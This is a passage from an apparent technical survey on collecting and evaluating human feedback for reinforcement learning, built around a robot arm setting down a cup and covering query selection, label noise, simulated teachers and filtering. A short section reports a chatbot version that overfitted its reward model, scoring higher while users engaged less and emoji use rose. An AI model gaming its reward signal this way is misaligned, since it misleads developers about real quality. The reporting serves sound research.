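The researchers also made 10% of the answers wrong on two of the tasks. Success fell sharply with both SENIOR's query selection and a competing method, so choosing distinct clips didn't protect the learner from errors once they had occurred. It might still prevent errors, since people should find distinct clips easier to judge. The experiments couldn't show this because a program answered every query using the true reward, which made near-ties as easy to judge as any other pair.

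Distinct motion may also be the wrong criterion in some tasks. Once the cup arm is competent, it moves downwards in every landing, and the difference that matters between two landings may be a wobble in the last centimetre. SENIOR's filter would rank such a pair low.

### Choosing when to ask

Some systems choose when to ask for help instead of which clips to show. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose SPARQ, which asks only when the agent's performance has worsened or has stopped improving for a set number of steps. It must wait between questions, and the total number of questions is capped. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program supplying the corrections.

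| When the system asked | Final success | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random steps | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions compared with asking at every step, but so did asking at random. The researchers attribute this to the task being simple, with help about equally useful at many moments. They argue that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly, which may tire people less. They also expect it to have an advantage on harder tasks, but this remains to be tested.

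A stall is also hard to interpret, because the arm may not have learned what people want, or may have learned it but not found a way to do it. Asking people to compare two clips would help mainly with the first problem.

In *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025) had the agent ask for feedback when it was uncertain about its next action. A contextual bandit is a simplified reinforcement learning problem in which each action earns its reward immediately and doesn't affect what happens next. Here, the agent had to choose a correct label for each item in a dataset. When the entropy of its policy, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeded a threshold, the agent consulted a simulated expert that either recommended a label or penalised a choice the expert wouldn't have recommended.

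By consulting the expert on fewer than 30% of steps, the agents beat two baseline methods. But more accurate experts didn't always help. These are the total regrets of one agent on one dataset, where lower is better:

| Expert's accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recommends a label | 111 | 134 | 175 | 137 |
| Expert penalises other labels | 101 | 119 | 127 | 140 |

The researchers suggest that bad advice made the agent try more options, while good advice, which it always followed, kept it from exploring. On another dataset, the expert's accuracy made almost no difference. An agent that explores too little can benefit even from random advice, so its performance can be a misleading measure of feedback quality.

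The trigger has the same weakness as asking about near-ties. Suppose the arm is equally likely to approach the table from the left or the right, and both routes work well. Its policy has an entropy of 1 bit, so the arm may keep asking for help with a choice that doesn't matter.

### Questions from the system and volunteered feedback

People can also decide when to give feedback. In a virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 44 people sorted crates while a robot carried the crates to and from a conveyor belt. Participants pressed thumbs up or thumbs down to judge whether the robot kept enough distance from the people and robots around it. One group saw the question after every third crate the robot delivered to the belt, while the other group could open it whenever they liked.

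| | Asked by the system | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 23 |
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |

The researchers measured information value by how well the answers reflected safety, not in bits. In the group that volunteered feedback, people who felt safer gave a larger share of positive answers, but the other group showed almost no such relationship. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

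The researchers also suggest that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, but their figures don't support this. The interval for that difference included zero, and in their estimates volunteered feedback became, if anything, slightly more positive as the robot came closer to hitting the person.

Answering nearly twice as often didn't noticeably increase people's effort. The groups reported similar workloads and spent about the same time on each answer, but with so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in workload.

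The experiment is stronger evidence against asking on a fixed schedule than against asking at all. The question always came just after a successful delivery, which may have encouraged praise, and any near miss might have happened a minute earlier. Asking right after the robot passed close to someone might have worked much better, but Coroiu and colleagues didn't test that.

### What silence can mean

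When people choose when to comment, the system can also learn from their silence. Suppose 20% of the arm's landings are rough, and a person comments on 60% of the rough ones and 10% of the gentle ones. A landing with a comment then has a 60% chance of being rough, even before the system reads the comment. Without a comment, the chance falls from 20% to 10%.

This works only if the system knows how often the person comments on good landings and on bad ones. Someone who is busy sorting crates may comment on 10% of each, in which case their silence doesn't help the system tell them apart. If someone comments only on good landings, silence suggests a bad one. A designer can estimate these rates by asking the person about a few randomly chosen landings, including some they didn't comment on. The designer needs to recheck the rates regularly, because people may fall silent when they are satisfied,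 tired or no longer paying attention.

Leaving out people who give no feedback can also skew the data toward the preferences of those who tend to respond. Four more people completed the virtual-reality experiment without giving any feedback, and the researchers excluded them. They may have been content, too busy to respond, or unsure how to use the menu.

It often makes sense to combine volunteered feedback with questions from the system. Volunteered feedback can reveal problems the designer never thought to ask about, and the questions cover situations in which people would otherwise stay silent.

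### How selected queries distort later measurements

Choosing queries well makes it harder to measure how good people's answers are. Suppose a person is right on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of near-ties, and 80% of all possible pairs are clear. That person would be right on 88% of randomly chosen pairs, but on only 60% if the learner asked only about near-ties.

| How the system chooses pairs | Clear pairs | Near-ties | Person's measured accuracy |
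|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80% | 20% | 88% |
| By how unpredictable the answer is | 20% | 80% | 67% |
| By how easy the pair looks | 100% | 0% | 95% |

The person is equally careful in all three cases. A designer who saw only the 67% might retrain the person, or set β too low for ordinary pairs. Repeat agreement and agreement between people change in the same way, so a project can't fairly compare these figures before and after it changes how it chooses queries.

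Comparisons between people can be unfair for the same reason. Someone who joins late in training will see harder pairs than someone who answered at the start, and so will look less reliable. The problem is worse when the system judges people against its own predictions, as Erskine and colleagues' crowd method does. If the system asks mainly about cases where the agent is unsure, those are also the cases where it has the least basis for deciding whether a trainer was right.

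The reward model's test scores can also mislead. If a system selects the pairs that are hardest for the model, the model will score worse on them than on typical pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* avoided this by scoring every method on the same 3,000 separate queries.

The simplest remedy is to choose a fixed share of queries at random and measure quality only on those. If the cup project chose 70 of its 700 queries at random and knew the right answers to them, it could estimate an accuracy of 88% to within about 8 percentage points. Random queries will teach the learner less on average, but they also protect against errors in the selection rule, which might otherwise exclude the situations where the rule is wrong.

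A designer can also correct the figures by weighting the answers. In the table, selection by unpredictability shows clear pairs a quarter as often as random choice would, and near-ties four times as often. Giving each answer to a clear pair a weight of four and each answer to a near-tie a weight of one quarter brings the measured accuracy from 67% back to 88%. The system must record the probability with which it chose each query to calculate these weights. It must also give every pair some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for pairs that are never shown.

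## Testing whether feedback that scores well trains a better agent

An accuracy of 88% or an information gain of 0.7 bits describes people's answers, but the designer wants a robot arm that performs better. The direct way to test whether a property of feedback matters is to train agents on feedback that differs in that property and compare how well the agents perform.

### Setting up a fair comparison

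Suppose the designer wants to know whether leaving out the least consistent people would improve the cup arm. The test has four steps:

1. **Make two sets of answers of equal size.** One holds 350 answers from the more consistent half of the people, and the other holds 350 drawn at random from everyone. Comparing the first set with all 700 answers would mix quality with quantity.
2. **Keep the learner the same.** Both sets need the same kind of reward model, learning algorithm, settings and amount of practice.
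3. **Train several agents on each set.** Each run starts from a different random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.
4. **Score every agent on the same test landings,** using a measure chosen beforehand.

The seeds matter because two agents trained on the same answers can perform very differently. If success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points requires about 17 agents per set. With five agents per set, a common number in this research, the difference would have to be about 20 points to have the same chance of detection.

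Running more random seeds doesn't show whether the result would hold for other people. Twenty agents trained on one person's answers still reflect only that person's feedback, so the designer also needs new sets of answers, ideally from different people.

"Equal size" can mean the same number of pairs or the same number of answers. If three people judge every pair, 700 answers cover only 233 pairs. A test that fixes the number of pairs shows whether the better labels train a better agent. Fixing the number of answers shows whether collecting several judgments per pair works better than using those answers to label more pairs.

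In interactive training, the agent's behaviour determines which clips people see next, so two teachers who start with the same agent will soon be judging different clips. Training on a fixed set of recorded answers avoids this and isolates the quality of the answers. Letting each teacher train a separate agent from start to finish is closer to real use, but then a difference in the agents' performance could come from the answers or from the clips.

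### Scoring agents without a true reward

Most published tests score agents by a programmed reward that the learner never receives. The cup project may have no such reward, but it can measure physical outcomes, such as peak force on the table, the share of cups left upright and the amount of water spilled.

For qualities that no sensor can measure, the designer can ask people to compare the finished agents. These judges should not have given any of the training feedback or know which agent is which. If agents trained on one set of answers would win 60% of comparisons, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. The clips should come from all the trained agents, since 200 clips of one arm would mostly show how that arm turned out. The judges also need a better view than the trainers had. If an overhead camera hid the cup's drop during training,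 judges who watch the same footage will approve the same mistake.

A reward model is unreliable for evaluating an agent trained with it, because the agent may have learned to exploit the model's errors. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an example from the development of 15 successive versions of a social chatbot. Version 12 scored higher in more than 70% of comparisons using a reward model trained on users' conversations, but people engaged with the chatbot less than before. That version also used far more emoji. The developers treated the high score as a sign that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model.

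Testing the reward model on pairs kept out of training takes less computation than training agents, but those pairs should come from the newest agent. In the chatbot project, one reward model predicted 72.5% of the answers in the latest batch it had trained on and 61.9% in the next batch. A designer can also check whether the reward model ranks whole attempts as people do. Kharyal and colleagues used a similar statistic, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, to compare their learned rewards with programmed ones. A designer without a programmed reward could use a person's ranking of the same attempts instead. Neither check replaces a test of the agents, because the experiments with six kinds of feedback showed that a reward model can correlate well with the true reward and still train a poor agent.

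### An early test of what makes a good trainer

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, asked whether the best performer also makes the best teacher. Their simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. It could finish by a shorter or a longer route. The robot earned 1 point for finishing. It lost 1 point for a mistake, such as dropping the sponge in the wrong place, which also ended the attempt, and 0.01 for any other step.

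The researchers first trained 100 agents without advice, as candidate teachers. They then picked agents of different types, including a specialist that nearly always took the shorter route and an all-round agent that had practised both routes.

| Candidate teacher | Total reward during its own training | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 333 | Mostly the shorter route; it never visited some situations |
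| All-round agent | −13 | Both routes, to a similar extent |

Each of the two agents then advised 100 new learners, recommending an action about a quarter of the time. The specialist's learners did only slightly better than agents that learned alone. The all-round agent's learners improved faster and reached a higher reward. New learners encounter many kinds of situations, and the specialist had no useful advice for many of them.

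The researchers then varied how often the advice came and how often it was right (the trainer accuracy C). When C was 75%, learners did not do significantly better than without advice, and more frequent advice slightly reduced their reward. When the advice was always right, they did much better even if they followed only a quarter of it. Most of the improvement came between 80% accuracy, where advice barely helped, and 95%, where it helped nearly as much as perfect advice.

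Those thresholds are specific to this task, in which one bad move often ended the attempt. The learners also followed advice at a fixed rate, however reliable it was. Agents that used Advise, which gives less weight to less accurate trainers, did benefit from a teacher who was right 80% of the time. The comparison of teachers used only one specialist and one all-round agent, both programs. It is good evidence that a teacher's own score can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens with human teachers.

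For the cup project, the result suggests testing trainers on the situations a beginner gets into, such as a cup held at a bad angle. Someone who can steer the arm to set the cup down perfectly may never have had to recover from a poor grip.

### A large test with people

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple ran a much larger experiment with human feedback in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged body to stand, walk and run. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback in the first 190,000.

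In each round, the system chose 200 pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed, and 50 people judged each pair. They could prefer either clip, call the clips equal or say that they couldn't tell, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs labelled "can't tell", at most 27 in a round. They then trained each reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs, drawing a different random 100 for each of ten runs. Altogether, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

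For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with a simulated teacher, which always chose the clip with the higher programmed reward. They scored every agent by dividing the reward it earned by what an agent trained directly on the programmed reward had earned at the same stage.

| Stage of training | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of feedback | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
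| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of teacher produced almost equally good agents until the feedback ended. After that, the agents trained by the simulated teacher performed better, especially at standing.

Meanwhile, people began to agree with each other much more. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. A designer who tracked only kappa would have concluded that the feedback was improving, even though the human-trained agents were about to fall behind.

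Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people were less able to guide the agent once its behaviour came close to the target. They also suggest that judging became easier during training, because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. Both could be true if most pairs late in training were easy to judge, but the few differences that still mattered were hard to see.

Another explanation is that the scoring favoured the simulated teacher, since the programmed reward that supplied its answers also scored the finished agents. If people had a different idea of what counts as standing well, an agent could have satisfied them and still scored 0.61. The majority's answers matched the simulated teacher's least often on the standing task, which also had the largest performance gap. Asking new people to compare the finished agents would help show whether people taught the agents less well or preferred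 different behaviour.

The first round allows a cleaner comparison, because both kinds of teacher judged exactly the same clips. The agents had not yet learned anything about the tasks, so the researchers could use one set of clips for all three. They trained new agents on this one round of answers:

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when people answered | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score when the simulated teacher answered | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
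| Share of pairs on which the two matched | 71% | 75% | 58% |

A score can exceed 1 because the reference agent had also only just started to learn.

People's answers often disagreed with the programmed reward, yet they trained better agents than the simulated teacher's answers did. The researchers attribute this to ties. At this stage, both clips usually showed aimless movement, and people often called them equal, while the simulated teacher always chose one, however small the difference in reward.

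### Training only on the pairs that people agree about

The researchers also tested filtering pairs by agreement, which many designers would try. They trained agents on each of three sets from the first round: the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest and a random 100.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
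| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Agents trained on low-agreement pairs performed worst on all three tasks, so agreement is of some use to the designer. But agents trained on the pairs with the most agreement were worse at standing and much worse at walking than agents trained on randomly selected pairs. They were slightly better at running, though the researchers describe that difference as within one standard deviation.

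An obvious explanation is that people agree about easy pairs, such as an upright cup against a smashed one, and these soon become redundant. Metcalf and colleagues did not test this directly. A test could compare high-agreement pairs with random pairs that have the same difference in programmed reward between the clips. If the high-agreement pairs trained agents as well as the random ones, the difficulty of the pairs would explain the result.

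The filter may also have removed useful ties. The researchers describe their agreement score as the distance from an even split between the two clips, so a pair that everyone called equal would score zero, as would a pair that divided people in half. The high-agreement set would then contain few ties, although the researchers thought ties had helped people outperform the simulated teacher.

Because 50 people judged each pair, the filter also had few careless mistakes to remove. If each person independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better clip, the majority of 50 will be right about 90% of the time. A project with one answer per pair would have a 40% error rate on the same pairs, so leaving those pairs out could help more there.

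The result comes from a single round at the start of training, when the agents could barely move. The high- and low-agreement sets also shared 27 pairs, because only 173 remained after the discards. The overlap probably made the two sets look more alike than they were. The same filter might have worked differently later in training, when people agreed more often.

### Later tests of filtering

The closest later test used chatbot replies. The developers in *CharacterFlywheel* had three people judge which of two replies was more engaging, then trained reward models on different versions of the answers. One kind of model scored each reply separately, and the other looked at both together. This table shows how often they chose the right reply on test pairs about which all three people had agreed:

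| Training answers | Replies scored separately | Replies scored together |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Only pairs with unanimous answers | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All answers, including conflicting ones | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random answer per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Requiring agreement made almost no difference to training but mattered much more for testing. On test pairs labelled with one randomly chosen answer, the trained models scored between 59% and 62%, barely better than the untrained ones, because errors in the test answers hid the improvement.

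The developers did not keep the number of pairs the same. The unanimous set left out every pair that had caused a disagreement, so it was smaller, but it reached about the same accuracy. The model may have learned more from each unanimous pair, but each one took three answers to obtain. The developers also tested only the reward model and did not compare trained chatbots. They add that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

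Other language-model results favour filtering. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, sorted preference pairs by how a reward model's errors on them changed during training. They called a pair "robust" if the error was low and steady, and "ambiguous" if it fluctuated and the model's predictions were close to guesses. They then trained reward models on different groups of pairs and used those models to train chatbots. The language model GPT-4 judged the chatbots' replies against reference answers.

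| Pairs used to train the reward model | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs only | 40.7% | 64.3% |
| All pairs | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| Ambiguous pairs only | 25.3% | 23.3% |

The robust set gave the better result with half the data. But "robust" here means the labels were easy for the reward model to fit, which doesn't mean people agreed on them. A model that chooses its own training data can also reinforce its mistakes. When the researchers reversed 40% of the training labels, a model that filtered its own data did worse than any other version they tried. Their full method, in which two models chose data for each other, did much better.

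*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also found that leaving out difficult pairs improved the trained model, in tests with four language models and two datasets. The benefit came mainly from excluding those pairs, since models did about equally well whether the easy pairs came in order of difficulty or at random. Difficult pairs did more harm in the dataset known to contain wrong labels. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compared sets of 5,000 pairs and also found that easy pairs trained better models under a standard method, but it argues that difficult pairs become useful under a different one. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite, keeping the pairs that a trained model separates least clearly.

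These papers define difficulty by a model's errors or by differences in score, so they neither replicate nor contradict the walker result. But together they suggest that a filter's value depends on how many wrong answers it removes for each useful hard question it throws away. After a majority vote of 50 people, few errors remain. Research cited by Zhang and colleagues suggests that between 20% and 40% of the pairs in open language-model datasets may be corrupted, so filtering could help much more there. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the error rate and the difficulty of the pairs separately.

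A sensible test for the cup project would compare the usual filtered and random sets of answers with a third set, made up of difficult pairs that several people had judged again. If training on the third set produced the best arm, the difficult pairs were worth asking about, but the original answers to them were poor.

### What simulated teachers leave out

Researchers use simulated teachers because a program can answer thousands of queries at no cost and in exactly the same way each time. That makes it possible to change one quality of the feedback and hold everything else fixed, as Cruz and colleagues did with accuracy. The usual simulated teacher differs from a person in several ways:

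- It adds up the programmed reward over each clip, so it can judge a near-tie as easily as an obvious difference.
- It has access to the exact positions and speeds in the simulation, while people judge what they can see in a video.
- It applies the same standard all the time, however tired a person would be and however much the agent has improved.
- It has one preference, while a crowd may have several.

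Many researchers add errors to make the answers more realistic. Some reverse a fixed share at random; the test of SENIOR, for example, reversed 10%. Metz and colleagues added noise that affected close pairs most, which is more like human error, but the mistakes still have no consistent direction. In *Residual Reward Models*, by contrast, most volunteers preferred some lower-reward clips because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy.

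People's beliefs about the agent can also affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that a single video about the agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences. If people believe the arm can recover from a tilted grip, they may prefer a clip that others would consider reckless. The paper recommends regularly showing people typical attempts by the current agent, and warns that unrepresentative examples would manipulate their answers.

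How much these omissions matter depends on what a study is testing. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same learner with a simulated teacher and with people on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with the simulated teacher and 75.5 with people, which obscures a large loss on one kind of task. On the two sets involving a two-legged walker, scores were 7 and 17 points lower with people. On the other five, the scores differed by less than 4 points, and the human-trained agents scored higher on two of them. Each score came from five seeds.

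Conclusions about how to choose queries may transfer less well from simulated teachers to people. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choosing the queries the learner was most uncertain about worked well with simulated answers. With answers from a real crowd, the new method did worse overall with queries chosen this way than with random ones, largely because of very poor results on two tasks. People may find the queries the learner is most uncertain about the hardest to answer, while a simulated teacher can answer them perfectly.

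Simulated teachers are useful for finding programming mistakes, ruling out methods that fail even with perfect answers, and measuring the effect of a known error. They are much less useful for testing anything whose benefit depends on how people make mistakes, such as an interface or a way of choosing close comparisons.

### How often researchers test with people

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, purely theoretical papers and papers published only as preprints. Fewer than half had tested their method on anyone other than the authors. Of those that had, 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough information about who the participants were.

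Their list has 22 entries for studies with outside participants and 23 for studies without, although one paper appears in both groups. Eighteen of the 22 gave the number of participants, which ranged from 4 to 143, with a median of 19. Samples are also small in research on robots that work alongside people. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed only studies with real participants, and classed ten of the 20 as pilots with fewer than 25 people. They identified five larger studies, but judged that the participants did not represent the people who would use the robots.

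Muslimani and Taylor also tested their own method, which teaches the reward model, before any person answers, that random movement deserves a low reward. Sixteen people gave 40 or 48 preferences to each of two learners, one with this early training and one without. The two tasks were to swing up and balance a pole, in one case by moving a cart. On each task, the early training significantly improved either final performance or learning speed. On the cart task, the method did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher.

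This is encouraging for simulated teachers, but the instructions made the human participants answer more like a program. The researchers told them to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher. They also said that a pole spinning in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. Twelve of the 16 participants also had a background in AI or machine learning.

The rating study by Kharyal and colleagues let its eight participants choose how many levels their rating scale should have. Each person rated clips of an arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and some gave a particular rating to only one clip. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar programmed rewards, which a simulated teacher would not do.

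The researchers took 100 ratings from each person for each task, trained five reward models on them, and then trained an agent with each model. They did this with their own method, R4, and with an earlier rating method.

| Task | People | Average reward with R4 | Average reward with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping | 6 | 1,410 | 724 |

Higher is better in both rows, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. On the reaching task, R4 did only slightly worse with people's ratings than with simulated ones.

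Averaging each person's five agents before comparing the methods is good practice. The reaching task involved 35 agents for each method, but only seven people provided the ratings, so treating the agents as 35 independent results would make the findings look more certain than they are. Seven of the eight participants worked or studied in computing, so the result may not hold for factory workers or for people who need a robot's help at home.

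The experiment varied the learner and kept the feedback the same, so it shows which method makes better use of people's ratings, but not which people gave better ratings or whether a 12-level scale trains a better agent than a 4-level one. The researchers released every person's original ratings, along with the clips and their programmed rewards, so others can test some of these questions without collecting new feedback.

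## Deciding whether to collect more feedback or better feedback

Suppose the arm still sets the cup down too hard and the project can afford another round of answers. The designer can buy as many answers as possible, or buy fewer and spend the rest on making them more accurate. When people's mistakes are random, the designer can use simple arithmetic to work out how many extra answers make up for a given error rate.

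### What random errors cost

Count each right answer as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If people err at random with probability p, the average answer is 1 − 2p, which is 0.8 at a 10% error rate but only 0.2 at 40%. Chance scatter in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so an average half as large takes four times as many answers to detect. The number needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)²:

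| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers needed to match one error-free answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound of the same form for a method that trains language models directly on comparisons. The gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2p) divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that errors are random and that the learner knows how common they are.

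The table also shows that cutting errors from 30% to 20% makes each answer worth 2.25 times as much, so more careful judgments are worthwhile if they take less than 2.25 times as long. Cutting errors from 10% to 5% makes each answer worth only 1.27 times as much. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected comparisons of chatbot replies, people took between 10 seconds and five minutes per pair. A perfect five-minute answer would be worth 30 ten-second answers only if the quick ones were wrong about 41% of the time.

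Some improvements cost much less than that. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, hired about 100 people with no background in robotics to judge recorded behaviour. On a simulated driving task, accuracy rose when people saw five worked examples with explanations, and rose again when the researchers also discarded work that failed a small check against expert answers. With both steps, the labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time.

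Asking people to review their own choices may help less. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. People reported only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the reply they had rejected.

The formula also assumes the same error rate on every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot replies, are noisy, but notes that errors concentrate on complex or ambiguous questions. If people are wrong on 5% of clear cup pairs, learning from those pairs takes about 1.2 times as many answers as it would without errors. If they are wrong on 45% of close pairs, which matter most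 late in training, learning from those takes 100 times as many.

### One answer each, or several answers to the same pair?

Asking several people about the same pair and taking the majority answer reduces random error. If five people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time.

But those five answers could have covered five different pairs. By the formula above, five separate answers at 70% accuracy are worth about 1.8 times as much for training as one majority label at 84%. Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote count. A unanimous vote of five such people is right about 99% of the time and a three-to-two vote only 70%, but both produce the same majority label.

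*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies this choice mathematically. Training on every individual vote can be faster than training on majority labels if the learner has a good model of how people answer, but majority labels are more robust when that model is wrong. A project should therefore store every vote, even if it trains on majorities at first.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared ways of spending 12,000 labels on language tasks. They drew the labels from datasets in which several people had already labelled each item. These are average scores over three models on two of the tasks:

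| How the 12,000 labels were spent | Detecting offensive text | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 items, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 items once, then two more labels for 1,000 suspect items | 81.6 | 59.1 |

Labelling each item three times gave the worst results on every task and model. The researchers identified suspect items by training a model on the first 10,000 labels and picking the items whose labels it fitted worst. Relabelling these items helped a little, but using software to correct for labelling errors, without relabelling, did slightly better on both tasks.

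*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found a similar pattern in three sets of emotion labels. A second extra label on an item improved predictions of other people's labels for it only about a third as much as the first extra label did. In simulations, spreading labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends single labels only when items are easy to get and people's accuracy is above some threshold. Clips of a robot arm are usually easy to get because the arm produces them as it practises. Clips of a rare accident are harder to get, so it makes sense to show each one to several people, as with test pairs.

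### When more people make the answer worse

Majority voting works only if people are right more often than not. On a misleading clip, such as one in which the camera hides the cup's drop, each person might be right only 40% of the time:

| People voting | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
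| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

With 25 people, the wrong answer would also look like a strong consensus.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports on students who judged from images whether white blood cells were cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When the researchers combined the answers of one, three, five and seven people, larger groups missed a larger share. In the less extreme conditions, larger groups made fewer errors.

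This happened because people tend to overlook rare things. Trainers giving thumbs up or thumbs down could also miss bad landings once the cup arm rarely makes them. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% but changed which images workers received feedback on. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them, instead of 20%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A cup project could similarly have its trainers practise on equal numbers of good and bad landings.

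Even when each person is usually right, shared errors limit what a crowd can add. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n people is worth when their errors have a correlation of γ:

Effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, 25 people provide about as much information as seven independent people, and 1,000 provide about as much as ten. If 8% of clips mislead most viewers, a majority vote will get those clips wrong even with an unlimited number of voters.

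Some existing robot datasets may contain too many errors for more feedback of the same kind to help. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's comparisons of a simulated hand turning a pen contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. If those answers were errors, collecting more like them would only push the learner further toward the wrong behaviour.

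Answers that disagree with the programmed reward may not all be errors. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on the same two sets of recorded movements, some with crowdworkers' answers and others with answers computed from the programmed reward. With the most consistent of the three learning methods, agents scored between 57 and 66 using crowdworkers' answers and between 50 and 65 using computed ones. A designer should check whether the programmed reward is a fair standard before deciding that people are wrong.

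### What larger datasets have achieved

Even accurate answers add little once the reward model can predict them, as when everyone compares the same upright cup with the same smashed cup. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that, for language models, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a smaller starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated comparisons improved it steadily.

How feedback is collected also affects whether more of it helps. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) trained models on increasing amounts of data from several human sources. Results improved steadily with HelpSteer3, in which people followed written guidelines to compare replies. With SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, results levelled off or declined, and ended up below those of the untrained model in every model family. Reddit comments also score well for being funny or visible,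 so adding more of this data didn't bring the model closer to what the researchers were measuring.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tried to separate the effects of scale, label noise and information content. They trained reward models of three sizes, from 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on four public datasets of comparisons of chatbot responses. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

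Training on more of each dataset usually improved accuracy on that dataset's own test pairs, but often left the RewardBench score unchanged and sometimes lowered it. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from a dataset about safety worked better than 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The larger models gained less from each doubling of the data.

When 30% of the labels were reversed at random to simulate noise, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. These figures overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that started at 70% accuracy would fall to about 55%, close to chance, if it kept 79% of its accuracy, and to 66.5% if it kept 95%.

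Accuracy can stay high despite so many errors because it depends only on which clip the reward model ranks first. If 90% of people prefer clip A, reversing 30% of the answers still leaves 66% in favour of A. The reward model becomes less confident but still ranks A first. Shen and colleagues saw this loss of confidence in their models, whose predictions moved towards 50% as noise increased.

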